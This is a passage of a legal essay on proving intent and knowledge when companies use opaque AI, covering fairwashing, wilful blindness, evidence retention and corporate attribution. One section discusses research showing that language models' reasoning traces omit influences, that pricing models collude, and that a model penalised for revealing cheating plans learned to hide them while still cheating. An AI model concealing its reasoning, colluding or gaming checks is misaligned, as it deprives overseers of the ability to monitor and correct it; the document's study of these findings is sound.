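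The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar compromise in *CK v. Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), which concerned a woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

A protective order can also prevent one claimant from sharing what they learn, so the next applicant may have to hire another expert to study the same model. Cofone and Strandburg add that an outside reviewer may need to understand both lending and machine learning, and that a reviewer's own interests can conflict with the public's. An auditor who depends on the lender for future work, for example, has such a conflict.

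### Explanations that can mislead

A company that can't or won't disclose its model may offer an explanation of it instead. Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fairwashing* (2019) how such an explanation can mislead. Their method generates many simple sets of rules that imitate an opaque model and looks for one that makes the model's decisions appear fair.

Suppose the lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants. A simple set of rules could match the model's decisions in 90% of cases and still approve 500 people from each group, by rejecting 100 white applicants whom the model approved and approving 100 Black applicants whom it rejected. The lender could then present these rules as an explanation of the model and truthfully report 90% agreement, even though the rules produce no racial gap in approvals.

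An expert who compared the real decisions by race would see the gap, as with the model that Slack and colleagues built to fool explanation tools. A court should therefore give more weight to a model's decisions than to an explanation from the party that benefits from it.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems. When Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions, the share of cases in which models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%.

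In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) examined whether accurate traces would at least reveal collusion. They had nine language models set prices over 300 rounds in simulated markets with two identical firms, and eight of those models also did so with three firms. They then compared the causal links stated in the traces, such as a rival's price affecting the model's own, with those that statistical tests found in the prices and profits. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the two sets of links matched.

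| Model | Profit-gain index, two firms | Faithfulness, two firms | Profit-gain index, three firms | Faithfulness, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | −0.55 | 0.44 |

The index, which Calvano and colleagues also used, is 0 for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits. The researchers calculated faithfulness differently for two and three firms, so faithfulness scores are comparable only within a column.

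GPT-5 had the most faithful traces in both markets but still kept profits above the competitive level. Across all the models, faithfulness was not significantly related to collusion. An investigator who examined only models with unreliable traces would have missed GPT-5.

The paper's subtitle overstates its results by saying that monitoring such traces "cannot detect collusion". The traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, included cooperative aims, and its prices matched them, so an investigator who read the traces would have had a good lead. The researchers' narrower conclusion, that traces can't be the only safeguard, is much better supported.

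The researchers' measurements are also rough. Sonnet's average with three firms comes from six runs with widely varying results. The researchers judged a firm's intent in each round by comparing its price with its rival's previous price, and counted a matching price as neutral. Two firms that both kept charging the monopoly price would therefore have counted as neutral in every round.

Lee and Park recommend checking actual prices and testing how a model responds to hypothetical moves by competitors. The second method also relies on altering the model's inputs, and they warn that it may fail if the model detects the test and adapts.

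Even a completely accurate reasoning trace would not prove price-fixing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it records a program's strategy, not an agreement between competitors. The trace is more damaging if a manager read it, because it then helps show what the company knew.

### Whether liability discourages records and tests

A company might therefore prefer not to keep readable traces, and it can often delete them lawfully. In *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court noted that companies commonly adopt document retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that following a valid policy is ordinarily not wrongful.

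A company could also train its model to write more innocent-looking traces, which may be worse than deleting them. OpenAI researchers (Baker and colleagues, 2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide the plan and often kept cheating. Similarly, if a retailer penalised its pricing model for mentioning price wars, the model might keep setting the same high prices without mentioning price wars in its traces.

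Nobody seems to have measured how many companies avoid keeping traces for legal reasons. The evidence on testing is somewhat better, since practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that their lawyers worried about bias tests surfacing in litigation. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act tries to reduce that worry by protecting the results of some voluntary self-tests from disclosure if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds.

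That protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers to apply for loans, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files. The rule therefore doesn't protect a lender that checks its scoring model in the obvious way, by comparing its approval rates by race.

Good records can also save a company a lot of money, as Yardi's source code did, and they are most valuable to a company that expects to be innocent. A company that suspects a problem gains most from keeping no records, so companies are least likely to keep them voluntarily in the cases where claimants most need them.

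### Lost records and records that never existed

American courts can punish a company for losing evidence only if it had a duty to keep it. That duty generally begins when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under the federal rule on electronic evidence, a judge asks whether the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the material and whether anything else can replace it. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

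Google let employees' chats disappear during the antitrust case *Epic Games v. Google*. In 2023, the judge told the jury that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google.

Suppose the mortgage lender rejects the applicant in March, replaces its model in April without saving the old version, and hears from her lawyer in September. Unless the lender had reason in April to expect a lawsuit, the court can't punish it under this rule for losing the old version. The rule also doesn't cover a test the lender never ran or a trace it never recorded. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information used to evaluate them for 25 months, but it doesn't expressly require them to save a working copy of the model.

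Under the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, employers should keep data on how their selection methods affect different groups. If an employer has not kept this data and employs unusually few people from a group compared with the relevant labour market, federal agencies may infer that its hiring process had an adverse effect on that group, so the employer gains little by not collecting the data.

Federal enforcement agencies can draw the inference, but it is much less of a threat now that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has closed its disparate impact investigations. The 2025 executive order against disparate impact also makes the future of the guidelines uncertain. Even when an agency draws the inference, it concerns the effect of the hiring process and does not show that anyone intended to discriminate.

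Title VII generally requires a disparate impact claimant to identify a specific practice. But if she shows that the parts of the employer's decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception suits a neural network that combines hundreds of inputs. An employer that says nobody can isolate the effect of any one input has largely conceded that the parts can't be separated.

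She must still show that the process as a whole caused the disparity, which requires data on the people it accepted and rejected. The provision would therefore not have solved Derek Mobley's problem in the Workday case, where hundreds of employers held the applicant records. It also covers only employment, so the mortgage applicant can't rely on it.

### Danfoss and Eturas

European law puts more pressure on the company that controls the information. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid the same basic wage to everyone in a grade but added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how Danfoss had calculated the supplements. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that the men earned on average 6.85% more than the women.

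In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that an employer whose pay system completely lacks transparency has to prove that it did not discriminate if a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. The court reasoned that workers would otherwise have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. To defend itself, the employer would have to show how it had applied its criteria, which would make the system transparent.

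An employer that used an unexplainable model to set bonuses would be in much the same position as the employer in *Danfoss*. Under that decision, the lack of an explanation hurts the employer, whereas in an American disparate treatment case it usually hurts the employee. But the burden of proof shifts under *Danfoss* only if the employee has evidence of unequal pay, and she may not know what her colleagues earn.

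In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice dealt with a claimant who had no such data. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, had applied twice for a job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. The court held that she had no right to learn whom the company had hired, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The refusal did not automatically shift the burden of proof to the company.

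*Eturas* (2016) applied a presumption to knowledge. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared booking system. In 2009 its administrator sent them a message saying it would limit online discounts to 3%, and then changed the software to do so. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but this took extra steps.

The Court of Justice held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined an unlawful scheme. The agency could rebut that presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the plan to the authorities or producing other evidence, such as a record of larger discounts. Because of the presumption of innocence, sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency knew of it. A national court could infer knowledge if there was other supporting evidence and the agency had a fair chance to show that it had not received or read the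 message.

The ruling could apply to pricing software if a vendor disclosed in a manual or update notice that its product pooled customers' confidential data. It would be much less useful if the vendor pooled the data without telling anyone. The ruling also leaves an agency some reason not to read its messages, although the agency would have to persuade a court that it hadn't read them.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

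The EU has written similar ideas into its law on defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose, the patient ordinarily has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive makes this easier in two ways.

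If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective, so the manufacturer can lose the case by withholding evidence.

The other presumption applies when, even after disclosure, the technology is so complicated that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury. If the patient can show that the unproven element is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with its own evidence.

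Neither presumption would help the rejected mortgage applicant or a hotel guest who paid too much. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not create liability for discrimination or purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, with disclosure duties and a presumption for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The strongest European rules about opaque AI therefore apply to injury claims, which don't require proof of intent.

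### Presumptions based on a system's errors

Cofone and Strandburg's proposed presumptions, which are based on error profiles, would apply much more widely, but they would lead to further disclosure and not directly to liability. A company using AI for socially important decisions would first disclose its error profile, its outcomes for different groups and how it calculated them. If it could not justify a lopsided pattern, such as errors mostly of one type, it would have to disclose more, perhaps about its training data or design choices. It could give the most sensitive material to an auditor or court.

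Sometimes it is easy to justify making one type of error more often than another. Criminal courts accept that protecting the innocent means some guilty people will go free, and a food aid office may reasonably prefer overpaying a few people to leaving families hungry. Cofone and Strandburg would be more suspicious if the type of error differed by group. They cite COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Its overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend, and more often wrongly labelled white defendants as unlikely to.

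A company can produce such a pattern without neglecting anyone. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when two groups have different underlying rates of reoffending or default, an imperfect score generally can't be equally reliable for both and also make each type of error equally often. Suppose a lender's model has these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
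| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default and are rejected | 350 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Total rejected | 500 | 200 |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 70% | 70% |
| Would repay but are rejected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

The model rejects the same share of would-be defaulters in both groups, and the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have defaulted. Yet applicants who would repay are four times as likely to be rejected if they are in group A. An interpretable scorecard that made the same decisions would produce the same gap. The pattern is a good reason to question the lender, but not to presume that it meant to discriminate.

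This is part of a broader objection that presumptions penalize people who use complex models for honest reasons. In the earlier expected-liability calculation, a presumption of intent raised the cost of the opaque model from $8.2m to $19.0m. A lender that chose the model purely for its accuracy would face the same increase as one that chose it to hide something. The lender that wanted accuracy might return to a cruder scorecard and turn away people who would have repaid.

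The objection is much weaker against a presumption that leads only to disclosure. An honest lender would have to explain its results and perhaps show an auditor its data, which is a much lighter burden than a finding of intentional discrimination. Cofone and Strandburg accept that calculating error profiles takes work, but they argue that AI designers are well placed to do it and should be required to supply them. Such a requirement would help a small lender that buys its model from a vendor.

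*Danfoss* and the Product Liability Directive also require more than complexity before they shift the burden. Under *Danfoss*, the employee must show a pay gap. Under the Directive, the injured patient must show that a defect or causal link is likely, unless the manufacturer has refused to disclose evidence. The objection is strongest against a rule that would presume intent merely because a company can't explain its model. Under such a rule, even an honest lender would have to save the version of the model it used and test it against interpretable alternatives before anyone sued.

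## Wilful blindness and recklessness

A presumption of intent would burden honest users of complex models as much as dishonest ones. The doctrine of wilful blindness is more selective, because it lets a court treat people as knowing a fact only if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it.

### The deep fryer case

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, wanted to make a deep fryer for Sunbeam. It bought a fryer made by SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for sale outside the United States, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any US patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's fryer. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling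 its product.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam to infringe its patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement. SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told Pentalpha that SEB had sued over the fryers. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that wilful blindness satisfies this knowledge requirement. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

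The evidence met both requirements. Pentalpha had researched the market and copied a successful product, so it probably expected SEB to have a patent. Its chief executive held many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The Court saw no reason for withholding information from the lawyer "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

A lower court had also ruled for SEB, but on the ground that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because a known risk can be much smaller than a high probability, and an indifferent person may make no effort to avoid the truth.

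Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also thought the doctrine unnecessary, because a jury can often infer actual knowledge from a person's efforts to avoid confirming what they believe. Evidence that a company avoided learning the truth can therefore help a claimant even if a court refuses to apply the doctrine.

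### The Model Penal Code and recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, instead treats a person as knowing a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Courts often describe this as a version of wilful blindness. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, calls that description misleading, because the Code does not require anyone to avoid the truth, and not all courts applying wilful blindness make an exception for sincere disbelief.

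Neither test defines "high probability". Simons thinks the Code's drafters meant more than 50%, since they used the weaker word "substantial" for the risk that makes a person reckless. Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge under either test, because disregarding a smaller risk is enough.

The philosopher of law Alexander Sarch thinks that the Code's rule misses some people who are wilfully ignorant and covers some who are not. In Sarch (2019), *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, one traveller sees a 30–40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately doesn't look. This traveller is wilfully ignorant, but the Code's rule does not apply because the probability is too low. Another traveller thinks the chance is 60% but has no feasible way to check. The Code counts him as knowing, although he has done nothing to stay ignorant.

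### Three hospitals

Suppose three hospitals use AI to read doctors' notes and choose the codes that determine how much Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays them. At each hospital, the software sometimes chooses codes for more serious treatment than the patient received. Criminal health-care fraud requires a hospital to have acted knowingly, but recklessness is enough for civil liability under the False Claims Act.

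At the warned hospital, engineers notice that bills in the most expensive category have doubled although patients are no sicker. They tell the finance director that the software is probably overcharging and that an outside audit would show whether it is. She cancels the audit and tells them to stop looking. Her conduct probably satisfies all three tests. The result would be the same if she allowed the audit but hid the engineers' warning from the auditor, as Pentalpha hid its copying from its lawyer.

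The incurious hospital buys its software from a well-known vendor and never asks how the software chooses codes. If its managers never suspect a problem, they meet none of the tests. A careful manager would have asked, but failing to ask is only negligence. The case against the managers is stronger if the vendor promised 15% more revenue from the same patients, because they may then have recognised a substantial risk.

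The careful hospital has independent experts check 2,000 randomly chosen bills, and they find nothing wrong. The software overcharges only for a rare procedure, in about one bill in 5,000, so a sample of 2,000 has a 67% chance of missing the error. The hospital meets none of the tests, which is the right result, although Medicare can generally still recover the money.

Small changes in what the finance director believed or did would separate the tests.

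| What she believed and did | *Global-Tech* | Model Penal Code | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought overcharging very likely and cancelled the audit | Met | Met | Met |
| Thought it very likely and did nothing | Doubtful | Met | Met |
| Saw one chance in three and cancelled the audit | Probably not met | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Saw strong evidence but sincerely believed the vendor's denial | Courts differ | Not met | Possibly met |

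The second row is doubtful because *Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions, and a manager who asks no questions may not have taken any. Simons reports that one federal appeals court has accepted "psychological avoidance", meaning a conscious decision to suppress one's curiosity, though its judges have disagreed about it. Simons finds the idea troubling because jurors can hardly distinguish a manager who suppressed her curiosity from one who was never curious.

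Courts also disagree about motive. Some find wilful blindness only if the defendant stayed ignorant to preserve a defence, so the finance director could reply that she cancelled the audit to save money. Sarch rejects this requirement. He describes a car company's chief executive who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. The executive turns down an investigation because he would rather spend the money on a new headquarters, and forbids his advisers to mention the subject again. Sarch would not let that motive excuse him.

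### Why general awareness is not enough

Almost every manager who buys a scoring model has read that such models can be biased, but the *Global-Tech* test concerns a belief about a particular fact, not about models in general. If a mortgage lender's managers think that one in five lending models discriminates unlawfully, and know nothing else about their own, they see a 20% chance that it does. That might be a substantial risk, but it is not the high probability that the test requires.

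Specific evidence can change this quickly. Suppose the lender finds an approval gap that income and credit history don't explain. If such a gap appears in 80% of discriminatory models and 10% of the others, the chance that this model discriminates rises to:

(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 67%

Managers who understood the finding and then cancelled further tests would be in much the same position as the warned hospital. But the claimant would have to prove that the managers believed the probability was high, not merely that a statistician would have calculated a high probability.

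Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, likewise predicts that awareness of general risks will rarely make an AI developer criminally liable, but that ignoring specific and repeated warnings might. It draws on *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which a woman's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and advice to muzzle them. The California Supreme Court held that conscious disregard of a danger to life could support a murder conviction. By contrast, a jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over a fire in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that executives had known the car's fuel tank was dangerous. Even recklessness can be hard to prove against a company that knew of a specific defect.

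### Choosing the model as the culpable act

An opaque model creates another difficulty for findings of wilful blindness, because people can avoid learning only what they could have learned. Simons points out that someone who could not have discovered the truth may be reckless but is not wilfully blind. This distinction hardly helps the hospitals, which can compare their bills with the doctors' notes. It helps the mortgage lender more, because the lender can test its model's effects but may have no way to find out exactly why the model rejected one applicant.

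A court could look instead at the decision to use such a model. Someone who gets drunk knowing they will drive home can't excuse a crash by saying they were too drunk to notice the danger. For crimes of recklessness, the Model Penal Code likewise disregards a drunk person's unawareness of a risk they would have noticed sober. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure. He had no control of the car when it hit them, but he had chosen to drive knowing he was prone to seizures.

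By the same reasoning, a lender that chose an opaque model so that nobody could later discover its reasons should not benefit from its ignorance. Sarch offers a moral argument for this. If ignorance always excused people, they could profit from crimes by arranging not to know about them. Courts respond that a wilfully ignorant person is as culpable as one who knows. Sarch tests that claim by imagining two people who are identical in their actions and everything else, except that one knows the incriminating fact and the other has deliberately avoided learning it. On Sarch's theory, people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for others' legally protected interests, and the two people may show the same disregard.

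Wilful blindness is not always as culpable as knowledge. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains that Sarch would apply the wilful blindness doctrine only to people who culpably breach a duty to inform themselves, because some people have a justification or excuse for not investigating. Simons discusses Sarch's example of a drug company that skips a study of a risk to a few patients because the study would delay treatment for many others and so deprive them of it. The decision may be wrong, but it is close enough to being justified that the company is less culpable than one that knows its drug will seriously harm people. A hospital that adopts an opaque diagnostic model because it detects more cancers could make a similar argument.

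The comparison with drinking is also imperfect, because drinkers know what alcohol does to driving, whereas a lender buying a model may know only that some models discriminate. The lender may also have chosen the model for its accuracy. It will therefore usually be reckless at most when it buys the model, and the rule on intoxication also establishes only recklessness. The argument could help under the False Claims Act, but not under a statute that requires knowledge.

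The case against the lender becomes stronger when it renews its contract, because by then it has seen the model's results. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, Sarch (2017) proposes that repeatedly and recklessly allowing oneself to remain ignorant should sometimes count as knowledge. He aims this proposal at professionals such as accountants who never quite decide to avoid the truth about a client's fraud. It could also cover the incurious hospital if, year after year, its managers ignored a risk they recognised. Ordinary people seem to share some of this intuition, since participants in Chan's lending experiment punished loan officers more for choosing not to look. But American courts have not adopted Sarch's proposal, and Simons would have them narrow even the existing doctrine, or suspend it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately.

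### Written instructions and learned strategies

Intent is easier to prove when someone has written it into the software. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit relied partly on the rules in Coscia's trading program. The program cancelled his large orders after a short time, when his small orders went through, or as soon as anyone filled a large one. The court held that these rules "clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

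Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court answered that lawful traders are willing to have their orders filled when they place them and cancel if something changes, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders filled. His records supported this. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in May 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Coscia v. United States*.

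A neural network trained to make money could produce the same records without containing any such rule. Bathaee suggests that it might merely imitate a pattern in past data, where prices rose after someone placed and withdrew orders. The records would then be much weaker evidence of what the network's owner wanted.

The owner of a learning system still has to give it a goal for training. A trader who rewarded a program for moving the price with unfilled orders would have written something close to Coscia's rules. If he rewarded only profit, investigators would have to rely on what he did after seeing the results. Suppose his exchange warns him about the cancelled orders, and he switches off the report that lists them. Wilful blindness could establish that he knew what the program was doing. Federal law defines spoofing as placing an order with "the intent to cancel" it, so prosecutors would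 still have to persuade a jury that he intended the cancellations, though his decision to keep the program running would help them.

### Where these doctrines stop

A person can avoid learning about a harm without wanting it to happen. The finance director who cancels the audit may hope that the bills are correct. Sarch therefore argues that no form of culpable ignorance by itself justifies treating someone as having acted with purpose.

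This matters most in constitutional discrimination cases, where even actual knowledge of an unequal effect is not enough to prove intent. Wilful blindness might help a plaintiff more in a lending case if the vendor's score used race directly. A lender that strongly suspected this and avoided confirming it could count as knowingly using race to make decisions, which is close to disparate treatment. If the score used only postcodes, a plaintiff could use the doctrine to show that the lender knew about the racial effect, but not that the lender wanted it.

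Liability for helping someone else commit a crime also generally requires purpose. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that two agencies and Congress had warned the company. They dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security treats this as a sign that knowledge and indifference are not enough. The dismissal is limited evidence, because prosecutors gave no reasons, but the conclusion fits the usual legal test for aiding a crime.

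Wilful blindness cannot create an agreement either. A court could treat a hotel manager as knowing that a pricing vendor pools its customers' confidential data if the manager strongly suspected it and told staff not to open the product manual. Sarch cites appeals court decisions that allow wilful blindness to establish knowledge of a conspiracy's unlawful aims, but prosecutors must separately prove that the defendant joined it. Knowledge could still be much of what a claimant needs to prove an agreement, as it was against the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*.

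Courts have also confined wilful blindness to existing facts, such as whether a bill is false. Simons notes that they have not applied it to future results, such as whether someone will die. A company that avoids learning the risk that its software will injure people would therefore be more likely to face a charge based on recklessness.

### When testing creates knowledge

If the careful hospital's experts had found the overcharging and the hospital had kept using the software, it would have acted knowingly. The incurious hospital could run the same software for years without ever learning of the overcharging. A lawyer who thinks only about proof of knowledge might therefore advise a client not to test its software.

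That advice is worst for a hospital that has already received warnings, because refusing to test may itself establish wilful blindness. It is also less useful to a hospital that would fix any fault it found, since knowing about a fault creates the most legal risk for a company that doesn't act on it. But even a hospital that acts may have to repay money because it tested. Suppose a test reveals $1m in past Medicare overcharges. Providers must report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it. If the hospital knowingly keeps the money, it risks triple damages of $3m plus penalties. A hospital that never suspected anything and never tested keeps the $1m unless someone else finds the error.

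Lawmakers can reduce this disadvantage by rewarding companies that investigate. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce triple damages to double if the company reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it and cooperates fully, provided that no case has begun and the company doesn't know of an investigation. Since 2025, Medicare's rules have also suspended, for up to 180 days, the 60-day deadline for returning an overpayment while the provider carries out a prompt, good-faith investigation into related overpayments. Under the same rules, a provider that is deliberately ignorant of an overpayment or recklessly disregards it counts as having identified it, so refusing to investigate doesn't postpone the deadline.

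A broader protection would stop claimants from using a company's own test to prove that it knew about a problem, if the company promptly corrected what it found. The privilege for some lenders' self-tests and the Texas defence for violations found through testing already work partly this way. Claimants would still need access to the underlying decisions to run their own tests, because otherwise a company could shield its most damaging evidence by putting it in a protected report.

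The protection should also depend on the quality of the test. A hospital could check only routine appointments, where it expects no errors, and present the result as proof of good faith. Pentalpha obtained a lawyer's opinion without telling the lawyer that it had copied SEB's fryer. A court would need to know who designed the test, what they already suspected and what information they gave the tester.

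Even a well-designed protection might not persuade the incurious hospital to test, because the hospital would still have to repay any overcharges it found. For a company that has received no warning, only a duty to test would remove the advantage of not testing.

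## Attributing an algorithm's conduct to the company

Wilful blindness and recklessness require that someone suspected something, but an AI system can cause harm that nobody suspected. Suppose a parcel company wants warehouse staff who will stay for ten years. A vendor trains a hiring model on the company's past employment records, with dates of birth removed. People hired in their late fifties rarely stayed ten years, because they retired, so the model learns to recognise long careers and rejects most older applicants, which nobody asked for or has noticed.

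A rejected 58-year-old applicant would have to prove intent if the courts accept Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly would also double any award for lost pay.

### Why ordinary attribution fails

The American rule of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer") attributes employees' acts and states of mind to their company when they act on the job and mean at least partly to benefit the company. Diamantis (2021) notes in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that this holds even when an employee disobeys orders. If a recruiter at the parcel company threw away older people's applications because he expected them to retire soon, the company would be liable for intentional discrimination, whatever its policy said.

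If the model does the same thing, the company may have no employee whose intent a court could attribute to it. The vendor's programmers don't work for the parcel company. Even at the vendor, a team wrote the software, and no single programmer's work was enough to cause the rejections. Harm can also arise when one company's software interacts with another's data, even when everyone at both companies acted properly. Collective scienter, which adds together what several employees knew, doesn't help either, because nobody at the parcel company knows any part of what the model learned.

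Diamantis argues that this gap encourages companies to automate even when automation is not otherwise worthwhile, because they escape the liability that came with employees. A simple scorecard would offer the same advantage at first, since it has no state of mind either. But if it deducted points for a long career, somebody at the company would probably notice, and the company would then know too. With an opaque model, the company can remain unaware of such a penalty for longer.

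### Diamantis: control and benefit

Diamantis proposes extending respondeat superior to software. An algorithm's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controlled the algorithm and claimed substantial benefits from it. Signs of control include designing, monitoring or modifying the algorithm, and being able to override it or shut it down.

Either condition alone would cover too much. A social network could be responsible under a control test for a user's crimes on its platform even if it gained nothing from them, and a benefit test could make people responsible for a search engine they merely use, because they benefit from it. Diamantis cites estimates that Google earns between about $10 and $359 from each user, while the average user values internet search at $17,500.

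Diamantis applies the test to the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car hit in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Under the test, the car's conduct would be Uber's, because Uber had designed and monitored the system, could override it and stood to profit from it. The answer is less clear for Wanda Holbrook, whom a robot killed at a car-parts factory in 2015. Her employer benefited from the robot but may not have controlled it, in which case her family would have to bring their claim against whichever company did.

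The parcel company benefits from its hiring model and can switch it off, so under this test the model's rejections would count as the company's own acts. But the company never denied rejecting the applicant. She needs to prove the company's state of mind when it rejected her, and the test covers only acts.

Diamantis had addressed states of mind a year earlier in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, which borrows a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include aids such as an address file or a calculator. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, Diamantis concludes that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" information on their servers and "intend" the decisions of their automated systems. The parcel company's files show whom it rejected and how long their careers had been, so a court might treat the company as knowing about the pattern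 even though nobody had looked. The company would then gain nothing by not testing.

This could go much too far. A large company's servers contain more patterns than its staff could ever find, and if the company intends every automated decision, an intent requirement no longer excludes anything. Diamantis replies that courts should infer a culpable state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, so a single strange rejection would prove little. He also mentions alternatives, such as William Laufer's proposal to ask what state of mind an average company of similar size and structure would have had. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes formal measures of corporate knowledge, which might help courts distinguish knowledge from stored data.

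The control-and-benefit test is also vague, and Diamantis admits that arguments over what counts as "substantial" would be expensive. But companies could easily get around a precise threshold by dividing their powers over an algorithm among several firms so that no single firm crossed it.

### Ayres and Balkin: risky agents without intentions

Other scholars would apply objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind in the software or the company's data. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin compare AI programs to agents that create risks but intend nothing, and would apply those standards to the people who design, deploy and use the programs. A court could presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability.

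Ayres and Balkin use libel as an example. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A language model that makes up a crime and accuses someone of it has neither state of mind. They argue that the malice rule exists so that people won't be afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program can't be afraid. They would treat the model like a defective product and ask whether the companies behind it had taken precautions, such as filtering its output. In copyright law, they would give an AI company a defence if it had taken reasonable steps to prevent infringement, even if some outputs still infringed.

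A careful employer would have foreseen that people hired at 58 rarely stay for ten years, and would have compared the model's rejection rates by age before using it. Under a standard of reasonable care, the parcel company is at fault if it didn't, but not if it tested competently and found no disparity. However, the federal age discrimination statute has no separate claim for careless discrimination, so Congress would have to create one.

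A presumption of intent would make a new claim unnecessary, but it is harder to defend because it punishes carelessness as if it were deliberate. The Constitution also limits such presumptions in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that "the law presumes" people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors could have taken this to mean that the prosecution did not have to prove intent.

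Objective standards can also discourage people from lawful activity, even if they can't deter a program. A newspaper that drafts articles with a language model might drop a true story for fear of a costly mistake. Ayres and Balkin's best answer is a defence like the one they propose for copyright, which would protect a newspaper that had checked its facts reasonably well. A presumption of intent without such a defence would protect the newspaper much less.

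### Gervais and Nay: functional intent

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that people who deny intent to AI systems overlook how often courts already establish intent without examining anyone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Gervais and Nay would similarly let a court treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and hold the people or companies behind the system responsible.

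The court would consider how independently the system acts, whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how risky the setting is, and how opaque the system is. If a company deploys a system it can't explain, the court could draw an inference against the company or require less proof from the claimant. The parcel company would then have a reason to prefer a model it could explain.

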